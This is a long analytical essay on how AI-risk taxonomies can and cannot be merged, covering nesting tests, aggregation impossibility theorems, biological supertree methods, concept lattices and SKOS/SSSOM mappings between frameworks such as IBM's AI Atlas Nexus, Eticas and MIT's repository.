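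Someone at the company has to decide who should act, and the labels "misinformation" and "high-risk" don't settle that. If the model had invented the story in reply to an honest question, the team that trains the model should act. But the operator asked for false stories, and any one of those requests could pass for a request for fiction. The team that monitors accounts can do more, because it can see hundreds of similar articles coming from one customer. The firms that host the websites would have to take them down. The company therefore needs an axis for where someone can intervene. IBM's atlas comes close because it sorts risks by where they originate, but that is not always the best place to stop them.

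### How a classification can be wrong

For a given purpose, some classifications are better than others. ISKO quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed that woodworkers, orchardists and artists will group cherry trees differently. Dewey added that there is still an objective standard, because one grouping will help a cabinetmaker and another will get in the way.

A classification is adequate for deciding what to do if any two items in the same class call for the same action.

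Suppose the company sends deliberate misuse to its accounts team, users' mistakes to customer support, and model faults to the training team. The category "misinformation" fails the test because it contains both the operator's false news, which should go to the accounts team, and a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose, which should go to the training team. Splitting it into political and medical misinformation would separate these two cases, but the medical category would fail as soon as someone deliberately spread false medical advice. Classifying by both entity and intent passes the test, because each combination goes to only one team. Anyone can check this against the company's rules.

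The test also rules out a classification that suits every possible purpose. Any two incidents differ in some way that could matter to somebody, so each class would have to contain only one incident, and the result would be a list rather than a classification. Claudio Gnoli, a scholar of knowledge organisation, has argued that an all-purpose classification is possible, and ISKO's article is a reply to him. His idea is reasonable if "all-purpose" means good enough for most people, and it then resembles Gilmour's general classification.

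A classification can also fail because its users lack the information to apply it, as a benchmark maker would with a category based on intent. Or it may lack a category that its purpose requires. AILuminate's twelve hazards may be a good list for general safety tests, but a company would be wrong to cite its score as proof that its model is safe to use around elections, since none of the hazards specifically covers false polling dates.

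Users with different roles sometimes disagree about whether an item is a risk at all. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) studied this for AI systems used in fraud detection, medical diagnosis and driving. GPT-4o listed the people involved in each case, such as surgeons, patients and nurses, and a tool based on a language model then predicted which risks in IBM's atlas applied to each person. The study counted a conflict whenever at least two of these simulated stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk, and found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for driving and 10 of 47 for medical diagnosis.

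These figures are weak evidence that users need different classifications. No real surgeon or patient took part, and every stakeholder used the same taxonomy. The method could also produce conflicts by accident, because one odd answer was enough to remove a risk. To allow for the model's sensitivity to wording, the team described each stakeholder's situation in several ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every wording that produced any risks.

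Suppose all eight stakeholders in the fraud case shared a concern, and the method dropped it for each of them independently 10% of the time. The chance of all eight keeping it is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the chance of all eight losing it is negligible, so the study would report a nonexistent conflict about 57% of the time. A better test would give real regulators, engineers and election officials the same incidents, have each group sort them with its own categories and with another group's, and compare the resulting decisions.

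## Why crossing classifications do not fit into one tree

Suppose regulators have sorted a set of incidents by who or what caused the harm, and engineers have sorted the same incidents by whether anyone intended the harm. They now want a single tree that contains both sets of categories. Whether such a tree is possible depends on how the categories overlap.

### The nesting test

Two classes are nested if one lies wholly inside the other, and disjoint if they share no items. A set of classes fits into one tree exactly when every pair is nested or disjoint. Biologists use the same test to check whether groups of species could all belong to one family tree, as Bryant explains in *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics*.

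The first half of the proof shows that if two classes in a tree share an item, one class must contain the other. The item has only one place in the tree, so every class that contains it lies on the path from that place up to the root, and classes on the same path are nested.

Conversely, a collection of classes forms a tree if any two are nested or disjoint and one class contains everything, which can be added if it is missing. For any class below the top, the larger classes that contain it all share its items, so any two of them must be nested. The smallest of them is its parent, so every class below the top has exactly one parent, as a tree requires.

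Now take four of the earlier examples:

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human | a: false news before an election | b: an editor prints AI text unchecked |
| AI | c: an AI agent lies in a negotiation | d: a chatbot gives the wrong dose |

No tree can contain both "human", the class {a, b}, and "intentional", the class {a, c}, because any two classes in a tree must be either disjoint or nested. These two share a, so they are not disjoint. Only "human" contains b and only "intentional" contains c, so neither is nested in the other.

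As in the earlier trees, splitting by entity first divides "intentional" into {a} and {c}, and splitting by intent first divides "human". The designer could also narrow one of the classes until they no longer overlap, as Weidinger and colleagues did when they defined misinformation to exclude deliberate falsehoods. But the name then covers less than it seems to, and someone who counts "misinformation" will miss the election case.

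The proof needed only one item in both classes and one item in each class alone, so it never used d. If c did not exist, "intentional" would contain only a and would fit inside "human". A designer who thought that only people could intend harm might well have built that tree. It would have worked until someone added an AI that lies on purpose, even though the definitions had not changed. So it is safer to test the definitions than the current data, by asking whether each of the three kinds of item could exist.

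If all the schemes sort the same items, checking the classes in pairs is enough to tell whether they fit into one tree. Comparing 24 subdomains with 314 risk types would take 24 × 314 = 7,536 checks, which would be tedious but not difficult.

### Refining and coarsening

Since the two groups can't keep all their categories in one tree, they might look for a new partition that reflects both schemes. Mathematicians have two standard ways to build one, but each loses something, though the loss isn't obvious at first.

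The common refinement puts two items together only if both schemes do, so its classes are the non-empty overlaps between a class from one scheme and a class from the other. For the four risks, this gives {a}, {b}, {c} and {d}. Anyone can work out the old labels from the new ones, so every distinction survives. But the classes multiply, as combinations do in a faceted scheme, and each holds fewer cases. The regulators also no longer have "human" as a single category and must add up two classes to count the risks it covered.

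The common coarsening links any two items that share a class in either scheme, then puts all items connected by a chain of links into one class. "Human" links a to b, "unintentional" links b to d, and "AI" links d to c, so all four risks end up in a single class. This keeps every original category whole, but the resulting class does not distinguish any of the risks from one another.

*Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations* (Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra, 2010) gives the example of a city planner who has grouped households by employment, religion and family, and wants a single grouping for planning policies. The refinement of these groupings puts two households together only if they match on all three. The coarsening can put together two households that match on nothing, because a third household matches each of them on something.

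Links like these are hard to avoid in a large collection of risks. If two schemes put the same items in a class for environmental harm, that class stays intact in the coarsening. But if one scheme puts even one of those items under privacy instead, the coarsening merges environmental harm with privacy.

### How many bits a merged label keeps

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the four risks are equally common, entity and intent are two independent questions of this kind, and their answers together carry 2 bits.

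In general, if the classes of a label have shares p₁, …, pₖ, the label carries

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

bits. This is never more than log₂ k, so a label with two classes carries at most 1 bit. Anyone who replaces the two axes with a two-class label therefore loses at least half the information. The table shows some of the options.

| Merged label | Shares | Bits kept | What the label omits |
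|---|---|---|---|
| Human; AI | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | Intent |
| Malicious use (a); everything else | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.81 | How b, c and d differ |
| Malicious use (a); rogue AI (c); accidents (b, d) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.5 | Whether a person or an AI caused an accident |
| Common refinement | 1/4 each | 2 | Nothing |
| Common coarsening | 1 | 0 | Everything |

A category that combines both axes can be a poor compromise. Sorting risks into "malicious use" and everything else provides only about 0.31 bits of information on entity and the same amount on intent.

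Real axes are rarely independent, so combining them into one label loses less information than it would if they were. With the shares in the 65-framework version of the MIT data, the answers to "is it human?" and "is it intentional?" together contain about 1.76 bits, so a two-class label would lose at least 0.76 bits.

Bits measure how much a label distinguishes, but some distinctions are more useful than others. A minister who only wants to know how much harm is deliberate loses nothing of interest by using the label whose values are malicious use, rogue AI and accidents. A company that sends users' mistakes to customer support and model faults to its training team needs to tell the two apart, and that distinction is the half bit this label omits.

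### Finer and coarser categories

Two schemes can differ in granularity without crossing. If one has a single class for false content and the other separates misinformation from disinformation, the two finer classes become children of the coarser one in the merged tree, and both schemes keep their categories.

Two schemes can merge into one tree even when each is finer than the other in some places. One might have a single class for privacy but separate classes for fraud and disinformation. The other might separate leaked data from guesses about people's private lives but group fraud and disinformation as malicious use. The merged tree can take the finer classes from each scheme, as long as each larger class contains exactly the items in the smaller classes under it.

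Two schemes are hard to merge when a class in one crosses a boundary in the other. Suppose one team records a victim's age as under 13, 13–17 or adult, and another records it as under 16 or 16 and over. A victim recorded as 13–17 could belong to either of the second team's classes, so nobody can convert the record without finding out the victim's age more precisely.

The teams can repair this by cutting the band at 16, which gives under 13, 13–15, 16–17 and adult. This is the common refinement again, but it produces fewer classes here because refining along a single ordered property only adds borders. Adding one border to the existing two gives four bands, whereas two unrelated axes with three and two values would have given six classes. Differences in granularity are therefore often worth repairing, provided that someone kept the original ages.

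### When the items differ

The two schemes so far have sorted the same items, but many AI schemes sort different kinds of things. CSET's framework sorts harms, for example, while the OECD's sorts uses of AI systems.

Suppose one team classifies hazards, meaning sources of danger such as a model that repeats its training text, and another classifies harms, such as a loss of privacy. No hazard is also a harm, so every class in the first scheme is disjoint from every class in the second, and the two schemes pass the nesting test trivially. The resulting tree has one branch for hazards and one for harms, and a leaked phone number has to be described in both. Refinement and coarsening don't help because they apply only to two classifications of the same set.

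The schemes are connected because hazards lead to harms. But one hazard can lead to several harms, and one harm can come from several hazards, as in Weidinger and colleagues' examples.

The teams can get a common set of items by classifying whole events, each with its hazard and its harm. This makes the schemes comparable, but it produces two axes because the classes cross, just as "human" and "intentional" did. For example, the events might be repeated text that harms privacy, repeated text that misinforms, and a guess about someone's politics that harms privacy. "Repeated text" contains the first two events, and "privacy" contains the first and third.

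### Why a vote does not settle it

A team combining dozens of taxonomies might hope to settle the crossings by majority vote, grouping two risks if most of the taxonomies do. Suppose there are three taxonomies, one sorting by intent, one by entity and one by harm.

| Pair | By intent | By entity | By harm | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election news and the AI agent's lie | Together | Apart | Together | Together |
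| The AI agent's lie and the wrong dose | Apart | Together | Together | Together |
| Election news and the wrong dose | Apart | Apart | Together | Apart |

The majority groups the AI agent's lie with the election news and also with the wrong dose, but puts the election news and the wrong dose in different classes, which no partition can do.

A cleverer voting rule won't help, because Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, worked out every rule that meets a few modest conditions. As Dimitrov and colleagues restate the theorem, there must be at least three items, and the rule must produce a partition whatever partitions go into it. It must also satisfy these conditions:

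- If every taxonomy puts two items together, the merged one does too.
- If every taxonomy separates two items, the merged one does too.
- Whether the merged taxonomy puts two items together depends only on which of the taxonomies put those two together. This is the independence condition.

The only rules that satisfy all of these conditions choose some of the taxonomies in advance, take their common refinement, and ignore the rest. Counting every taxonomy equally means using them all, which produces the full refinement with all its classes. A rule that uses only one taxonomy returns that taxonomy unchanged.

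Chambers and Miller (2010), in *Rules for Aggregating Information*, trace the result to a theorem that Mirkin published in 1975. The theorem combined independence with the condition that if all the input partitions are identical, the output is that same partition. They call the resulting rules oligarchic because a fixed group decides everything.

Three taxonomies are enough to show the main step of the proof. Suppose the merged taxonomy puts two items together whenever any two of the three taxonomies do. Suppose also that taxonomies 1 and 2 put x with y, taxonomies 2 and 3 put y with z, and only taxonomy 2 puts x with z. The merged taxonomy must put x with y and y with z, so it must also put x with z. Taxonomy 2 was therefore enough on its own to put x with z. By independence, and a further step showing that the same rule applies to every pair of items, taxonomy 2 is always enough.

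The same argument shows that taxonomy 1 is always enough to put two items together. Now suppose that only taxonomy 1 puts x with y, only taxonomy 2 puts y with z, and no taxonomy puts x with z. The merged taxonomy still has to put all three together, which breaks the second condition, so majority voting is impossible. In general, if two groups of taxonomies are each enough to put items together, the taxonomies they share are enough too. Repeating this leads to one smallest group, whose members must all agree.

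For AI risks, the condition of keeping unanimous groupings seems hard to object to. The condition of keeping unanimous separations is less obvious, since a government that wants a five-line summary may be happy to combine things that every expert separates. But dropping this second condition hardly helps. Dimitrov and colleagues show that doing so allows only one new rule, which always puts everything in a single class.

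Of the conditions, I would expect a team to give up independence, except that the place of two risks could then change because someone reclassified a third. A team preparing one printed report might not mind, but users of a growing database would see old records move for reasons unrelated to those records. Requiring the rule to work for every possible input is too strict for a team merging five particular taxonomies, which might happen to nest, but it is reasonable for a repository that keeps adding new ones.

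The theorem also treats taxonomies purely as groupings. A team that reads the definitions has more information and can make a sensible judgment about a particular crossing, but it can't turn those judgments into a general rule that meets all the conditions.

Unanimity alone does not determine a single partition. In the four-risk example, both schemes separate a from d and b from c, and no two risks are grouped together in both. Of the 15 ways to partition four items, seven keep these separations, including both original schemes. Neumann and Norton (1986), in *Clustering and isolation in the consensus problem for partitions*, similarly emphasise a range of acceptable partitions over a single one.

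### What biologists do with conflicting trees

Most AI taxonomies have several levels, so a theorem about flat partitions covers only part of the problem. Biologists often have conflicting family trees for the same set of species and have developed many methods for combining them into a consensus tree.

The strict consensus tree contains only the classes that appear in every input tree. The majority-rule tree contains those that appear in more than half. The majority-rule result is always a tree because any two of its classes must appear together in at least one input tree, where they are either nested or disjoint.

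These consensus methods avoid contradictions by leaving out classes. If one tree splits the four risks by entity and another splits them by intent, the only classes they share are the whole set and the single risks, so the strict consensus is a flat list of the four risks. Majority rule gives the same list for two trees, but if a third tree also splits by intent, it returns the intent tree and loses the split by entity.

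For biologists, agreement among most trees can be good evidence. Bryant notes that independently derived trees are unlikely to share a group by chance, so a group that keeps appearing is probably real. AI taxonomies are often not independent, because designers borrow from each other, as Slattery and colleagues did from Weidinger and colleagues. Biological trees can also share sources. *The (Super)Tree of Life* (Bininda-Emonds, Gittleman and Steel, 2002) reports the criticism that a family tree of mammals used five source trees based on the same bat data. But species have a true history for a tree to match, and AI risks do not. If ten AI taxonomies split risks by intent, that shows the split is popular, but a privacy officer may still need another axis.

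The loose consensus tree is more promising for risk taxonomies. It keeps a class from any input tree if that class crosses no class in the others. In Bryant's example, one tree has the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, and another has the group {a, b, c}. The loose consensus keeps {a, b}, which fits inside {a, b, c}, and drops {c, d} and {a, b, c}, which cross each other. If one taxonomy has detailed classes for cyberattacks and the others have only a general one, this method would keep the detailed classes.

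All these methods require every tree to contain the same items, but AI frameworks share only some of their items. Biologists call a tree built by combining trees with different items a supertree.

Steel, Dress and Böcker (2000) proved in *Simple but Fundamental Limitations on Supertree and Consensus Tree Methods* that no supertree method can guarantee three desirable properties together when the input trees are unrooted, meaning they show how the branches join but not where the top is. The first is that the order of the input trees makes no difference. The second is that renaming the items changes only the names in the result. The third is that the method returns a tree containing all the input trees whenever one exists.

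The proof in *Unrooted Supertrees* (Böcker, 2004) uses three small trees on six items, which fit together in exactly two ways. Swapping two pairs of names leaves the set of input trees unchanged but turns each combined tree into the other. A method that picks one of them must therefore rely on the names or the order of the input trees. This doesn't apply to risk taxonomies, which have an agreed top, "AI risks". For trees with a top, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds a combined tree whenever one exists.

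Another of the limits does apply. Suppose four taxonomies cover the same five risks, and each has just one group:

| Taxonomy | What it groups | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False health tips and false election news | Both mislead the public |
| 2 | False election news and voice-cloning scams | Both deceive on purpose |
| 3 | Voice-cloning scams and leaked bank details | Both cost people money |
| 4 | Leaked bank details and police surveillance | Both involve personal data |

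A merged tree cannot always keep every relationship that some taxonomy supports and none contradicts, though this seems a fair requirement. Taxonomy 1 puts health tips closer to election news than to surveillance, and taxonomy 2 puts election news closer to scams than to surveillance. No taxonomy contradicts either relationship. To keep both, the tree must have a class that contains health tips, election news and scams but not surveillance. By the same reasoning, taxonomies 3 and 4 require a class that contains scams, bank details and surveillance but not health tips. These classes cross, because both contain scams and neither contains the other, so no tree can have both.

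A team could therefore accept only undisputed relationships and still end up with a contradiction. Wilkinson, Thorley and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement in *Some Desiderata for Liberal Supertrees*: the merged tree should keep any relationship from one tree that the other trees do not contradict, either singly or in combination. This is sensible, but it requires the team to examine all the taxonomies together. Comparing them two at a time isn't enough when they contain different items, because every pair may be compatible even if the whole collection is not.

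Merging can also create groups that nobody proposed. Suppose one taxonomy groups election news with satire, separate from power cuts, and another groups election news with deepfakes, also separate from power cuts. The algorithm that Bininda-Emonds and colleagues describe would put election news, satire and deepfakes in one class. Although this class doesn't contradict either taxonomy, neither supports it, because neither includes both satire and deepfakes.

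Steel and Velasco (2014), in *Axiomatic opportunities and obstacles for inferring a species tree from gene trees*, studied a condition much like independence. Suppose a company that makes only chatbots removes the robot risks from several taxonomies and then merges them. The condition requires that merging first and removing the robot risks afterwards give the same tree, or a more detailed version of it. When the trees cover different items, no method can satisfy both this condition and unanimity while also ignoring every tree that has only one or two items, all of which appear in other trees.

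Steel and Velasco themselves conclude that the condition is too strong, because an extra species can be evidence about how the others are related. This argument is weaker for AI risks, because a robot risk is not evidence about the true history of chatbot risks. A team that regroups its chatbot risks after adding a robot risk therefore needs some practical reason for doing so.

### Categories with several parents

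A class can have more than one parent. A designer could put the election case under both "human" and "intentional", and both classes would stay whole. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, builds such structures systematically.

You begin with a table of items and their properties. A concept pairs a set of items with a set of properties, where the items are exactly those that have all the properties, and the properties are exactly those that all the items share. For example, {a, b} with "human" is a concept. The set {a, d} is not the item set of any concept, because a and d share no properties, and all four risks trivially satisfy an empty set of properties.

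The four risks produce ten concepts: one for all the risks, four for the single properties, four for the single risks, and an empty one at the bottom for risks that are human, AI, intentional and unintentional at once. The concepts form a concept lattice when ordered by which sets of risks contain which others. Each single risk has two parents, so risk a sits under both "human" and "intentional".

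The objection is correct. A concept lattice holds both schemes without loss, and so do simpler hierarchies that allow several parents. They can do this because they drop the rule that each class has exactly one parent, but they also lose some of the advantages of a single tree. Totals can count a case twice, and inheritance can produce conflicts. If a company sends everything under "human" to its accounts team and everything under "misinformation" to its training team, the election case inherits both instructions, and someone has to decide which one to follow.

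Lattices also grow quickly. With k yes-or-no axes and at least one item for every combination of values, each axis can be fixed at "yes", fixed at "no" or left open, so the lattice has 3ᵏ concepts, plus one with no items. Ten axes give 59,050 concepts. A faceted scheme needs only 20 labels for the same axes, and a database can assemble any other class when a user searches for it.

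## Mapping categories between taxonomies instead of merging them

With a mapping, two organisations can compare their records while each keeps its own taxonomy. Suppose a company files the election case under "disinformation", while a regulator has only the wider category "false content". The mapping needs one line stating that the regulator's category is broader. The company can then report the case to the regulator as false content and keep its own label for all other uses. Categories that cut across each other, such as "human" and "intentional", cause no problem because they don't have to fit into one hierarchy.

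### Five kinds of match

SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is a common vocabulary for mappings. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it as a standard in 2009. It has five relations for linking a category in one scheme to a category in another. The table gives an example of each from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to IBM's software for linking AI risk taxonomies. Most of the examples involve the twelve risks of generative AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed in 2024.

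| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People can use the two categories interchangeably for a wide range of purposes | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | People can use them interchangeably for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" |
| Broad | The other category is wider | From IBM's "evasion attack" to NIST's "information security" |
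| Narrow | The other category is narrower | From NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" to IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | The categories are connected in some other way | IBM's "toxic output" and AILuminate's "violent crimes" |

Exact, close and related matches hold in both directions. A broad match in one direction is a narrow match in the other.

Programs often chain links. If A matches B and B matches C, they infer that A matches C. SKOS allows this only for exact matches. Chaining close matches could link categories that have little in common. For example, IBM's "toxic output" is close to two NIST categories, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". Chaining would make those two close to each other, but NIST separates them, and instructions for a violent attack have little in common with intimate pictures that someone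 faked or published without consent.

A program that chains two broad matches can't infer a third, but it may infer SKOS's weaker relation for a category that lies somewhere above another. Related matches can't be chained at all. If they could, almost any two risks would count as related through enough intermediate ones.

SKOS relations are also a weaker basis for counting than they seem. A "broader" link in SKOS records that somebody regards one idea as wider than another but, as Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) point out in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, it implies nothing about the items in the two categories. People who use the link have to check whether every case under the narrower category belongs under the wider one.

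### Recording who made a match

Experts can disagree about whether a match is exact, so it helps to record who decided and how. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a format for doing this. An SSSOM file is a table with one row for each link and a header with details such as the licence and date. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* includes a sample row that links "violent crimes" to "harmful output". The row lists the relation ("related"), the author's email address, the date, a comment and a justification, in this case that a person chose the link by hand. Other standard justifications include similar wording and chaining. Readers can therefore tell whether someone compared the two definitions or a program inferred the link.

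Such details would help explain oddities in IBM's own data. For example, AILuminate's "hate" is listed as both a close match and a related match to the same NIST category. The combined record doesn't include who made each match, so you would have to check the SSSOM files to find out whether two people disagreed or one person made a mistake.

IBM's software can also propose links, either by comparing numerical representations of what the descriptions mean or by asking a language model whether two risks are related. IBM says it is essential that people verify the results.

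### Three systems for AI risks

IBM built AI Atlas Nexus, first called Risk Atlas Nexus, to connect its AI Risk Atlas to other taxonomies. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) had in mind organisations that want to adopt a new taxonomy but have already sorted their assets by an old one. Nexus stores each taxonomy separately and keeps the links between them in SSSOM files. In November 2025 it held 556 risks.

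The links let people use work done for a different taxonomy. In Nexus, IBM's "toxic output" has no recommended actions of its own, but its links to NIST's categories lead to more than 30. Because those categories are only close matches, some of the actions may concern self-harm or illegal activities instead of abusive language, and the user has to pick out the relevant ones.

The Eticas taxonomy, by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, has 70 subcategories in its July 2026 version and links to 18 frameworks, including laws, standards and research taxonomies such as the AI Risk Repository and AIR 2024. The taxonomy separates risks from mechanisms, which are the ways a risk surfaces. For example, leakage of personal data is a risk, and its mechanisms include disclosure, in which a model reveals to one person what another typed in, and memorisation, in which it repeats personal data from its training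 text.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that many lists put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third a root cause. Separating them should make mapping more reliable, because people are less likely to match a harm in one taxonomy with one of its causes in another. But outsiders can check only part of the result, since the company has published 32 of the 70 subcategories.

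Golpayegani and colleagues offer two vocabularies that help when taxonomies sort different kinds of things. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes, including risk source, consequence and impact, with relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower classes, such as particular risk sources and purposes. One of their test cases is VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. Ambiguous questions in the victim's questionnaire could make the score too low, which could leave the victim without protection. A taxonomy of hazards would include the ambiguous questions, and a taxonomy of harms would include the attack. The only SKOS relation that fits this pair is "related", whereas AIRO can record the steps that lead from the questions to the attack.

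AIRO and VAIR began as a single vocabulary. The team worked through seven versions of the EU's AI Act between 2021 and 2024 and found that the general concepts stayed largely the same while the specific ones kept changing, so it put the general concepts in AIRO and the specific ones in VAIR. Of the 63 works that cite AIRO, 22 reuse it, compared with 8 of the 58 that cite VAIR. IBM used AIRO in building Nexus.

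### Few matches are exact

Eticas has published an undated mapping file, apparently from before the July 2026 version, that links 23 categories and sub-groups to outside frameworks. Anyone can count the relations in it. The table also includes the two subcategories whose links Galdon Clavell and colleagues set out in full.

| Source of links | Exact | Close | Broad | Narrow | Related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
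| Older Eticas file | 13 | 110 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 154 |
| Leakage of personal data | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Worse outcomes for protected groups | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only 8% of the links in the file are exact, which limits how well a central taxonomy can connect other frameworks. Linking Eticas and 18 other frameworks directly to one another would take a list for every pair, or 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 lists. Linking each framework only to Eticas takes 18. But a program that maps IBM's categories to MIT's through Eticas has to chain two links, and it may do that only if both are exact. The file's 13 exact matches produce 11 exact links between categories outside Eticas, and six of those go through a single category, "Environmental Impact".

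Some of the 11 look doubtful. "Environmental Impact" is an exact match to both MIT's "environmental harm" and an OECD principle labelled "Inclusive growth, sustainable development & environmental sustainability". Chaining the two matches would equate MIT's subdomain with a principle that covers inclusive growth, which is largely about the economy. It would also make IBM's environmental risk an exact match to MIT's, though IBM calls them only related. IBM also uses "related" for its links from toxic output and evasion attacks to MIT's subdomains, so the label may reflect a general habit rather than a judgement about the environment.

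Four of the 13 exact matches are to combinations of categories. For instance, Eticas matches "Governance" exactly to an entry in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The entry is labeled "A.2 Policies + A.3 Internal organization", but its identifier is for A.2 alone. A program that uses the identifier will therefore equate governance with having policies, a mistake that a person reading the label would avoid.

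Galdon Clavell and colleagues now give a good reason to avoid such matches: a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. Their entry for worse outcomes for protected groups has a close match to the ISO control that requires an impact assessment, and no exact matches. Even "close" seems too strong, since a company can carry out an assessment and still discriminate.

### A chain that claims too much

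Galdon Clavell and colleagues list four exact matches for leakage of personal data: IBM's "revealing personal information in output", MIT's privacy subdomain, and entries in AIR 2024 and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Chaining the first two matches makes IBM's risk and MIT's subdomain the same category.

The definitions don't support this, because IBM's category is narrower than MIT's. IBM's *Exposing personal information risk for AI* covers cases where a model's output reveals personal data from its training data, fine-tuning data or prompt. MIT's subdomain covers such leaks, but it also covers AI systems that correctly infer sensitive information, such as a chatbot that infers from a man's writing that he is gay. PromptRiskDB's *Exposing personal information*, which appears to copy MIT's data, fits this reading, because it lists IBM's risk as one entry within the subdomain.

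The problem is the link between Eticas and MIT. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues tested this risk, its three mechanisms were disclosure, memorisation and contamination between customers' data. None of them involves inference, so the exact match to IBM is reasonable, but the match to MIT should be broad.

The older Eticas file has no entry for leakage of personal data, so it doesn't show what the team intended. It marks two wider categories, "Privacy & Confidentiality" and "Model-level privacy", as only close matches to MIT's subdomain, although the definition of "Privacy & Confidentiality" mentions inferring personal information. Oddly, the narrower leakage category, which leaves out inference, later received the stronger match.

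This matters most when someone uses a test of one category as evidence about another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply their grading to published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The test placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often the model revealed them. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The team gives these results the worst grade, E, and argues that one mapped risk can supply evidence for seven frameworks.

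That argument works only when a model fails. Leaks are part of MIT's subdomain, so a model that leaks email addresses has a problem there too. But if the model had passed, the result would not have covered inference. Only failures carry over from a narrower category to a broader one. A company that relied on the exact match could report a clean result for all of MIT's subdomain after testing only part of it.

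### Drift along chains and between versions

Small mismatches between categories can add up to a large one over a long chain of mappings. Suppose every category contains 100 cases and shares 90 of them with the next, so a check of any single link finds 90% agreement. If each step loses a different ten of the original cases, categories two links apart share 80 cases, those five links apart share 50, and those ten links apart share none.

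A correct match can also become wrong when a category changes. In version 3.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy, Galdon Clavell and colleagues widened leakage of personal data to include confidential and proprietary data, and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new one, so old links still work. But suppose a company recorded 30 leaks of personal data last year, and this year records another 30 plus 12 leaks of trade secrets. Its total for the category rises from 30 to 42, although personal data leaked no more often. IBM has a separate risk for revealing confidential information, so its risk for personal data is now narrower than the Eticas category it used to match.

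Galdon Clavell and colleagues record which version of the taxonomy each audit used, so later readers can look up what a category meant at the time. But people can't always tell from the version number that a match needs checking. Under the numbering rules Eticas published with version 1.4.0, structural breaks that affect identifiers require a new major version, but a refined definition needs only a patch, the smallest kind of update.

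Small differences in wording can change what a category contains. The Eticas mapping file has two labels for MIT's privacy subdomain, one with "correctly inferring" and one with just "inferring". If a system wrongly guesses that someone is gay, the case fits only the "inferring" label, even though the wrong guess could do as much harm as a right one.

### What older mapping projects teach

The US National Library of Medicine has run a much larger mapping project since the 1980s. The Metathesaurus of its Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links more than a hundred medical vocabularies, including the ICD. Editors group names with the same meaning into a concept with its own identifier. The word "cold" belongs to several concepts, including the illness, low temperature and, as an abbreviation, chronic obstructive lung disease. This handles both jingles and jangles because people search by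 concept rather than by name.

The Metathesaurus keeps its sources' hierarchies, which don't always agree. Olivier Bodenreider reported in 2001 that the combined hierarchical links contained circles, so someone who kept moving to a broader concept could end up back at the start. Each hierarchy may have no circles on its own, but a user who combines them has to watch for them.

UMLS also has a better way to retire categories than a plain redirect. When editors retire a concept, they can record whether its replacement is synonymous, broader, narrower or only related. If Eticas did the same, a program that looked up the old category for personal data would find that the new one is broader, and could warn the user before adding the counts together.

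The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, arranges one set of items in several ways. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, is CWE-79. It comes under injection in the view for researchers and under data neutralization issues in the view for software developers. Because both views use the same identifier, researchers and developers can compare counts without matching categories between the views. AI regulators and engineers could also have separate views, but they would first have to agree on a list of risks, and the existing taxonomies don't share one.

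Biologists have developed more precise relations than those in SKOS. Nico Franz and colleagues compare groups of organisms using five set relations: the two groups are equal, the first contains the second, the second contains the first, they partly overlap, or they share nothing. SKOS has no relation for partial overlap, so mappers tend to call it "close" or "related". It also has no relation for categories that share nothing, which would be useful for the two kinds of "privacy" that have only a name in common.

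*Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz et al., 2016) compares the primate sections of the 1993 and 2005 editions of a standard list of mammals, which had 317 and 483 groups. The team stated 402 relations between groups in the two editions, and software worked out the relation for all 153,111 possible pairs. Nearly one name in three did not reliably refer to the same group in both editions, even though the same biologist, Colin Groves, wrote both sections.

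The relations partly explain the contrast with the Eticas file, where 154 links yield 11 exact ones. If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C, and a program can infer this even if no two of the groups are equal. But if A lies inside B and B only overlaps C, then A may lie inside C, overlap it or share nothing with it, so a person has to check. Biologists also have an advantage over AI researchers because two lists of primates mostly cover the same animals.

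Software of this kind can also find contradictions. In the older Eticas file, NIST's category for harmful bias is broader than the sub-group "outcome disparities" but narrower than the sub-group "representational harm". If these are relations between sets, outcome disparities must lie inside representational harm, yet Eticas treats the two as separate. Whoever made the links probably had a different part of NIST's category in mind each time, since one of the category's labels adds "representational dimension" in brackets. SKOS doesn't count this as an error, but a program that used the five set relations would reject the links if it were also given the rule that the sub-groups are separate.

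### What a mapping cannot do

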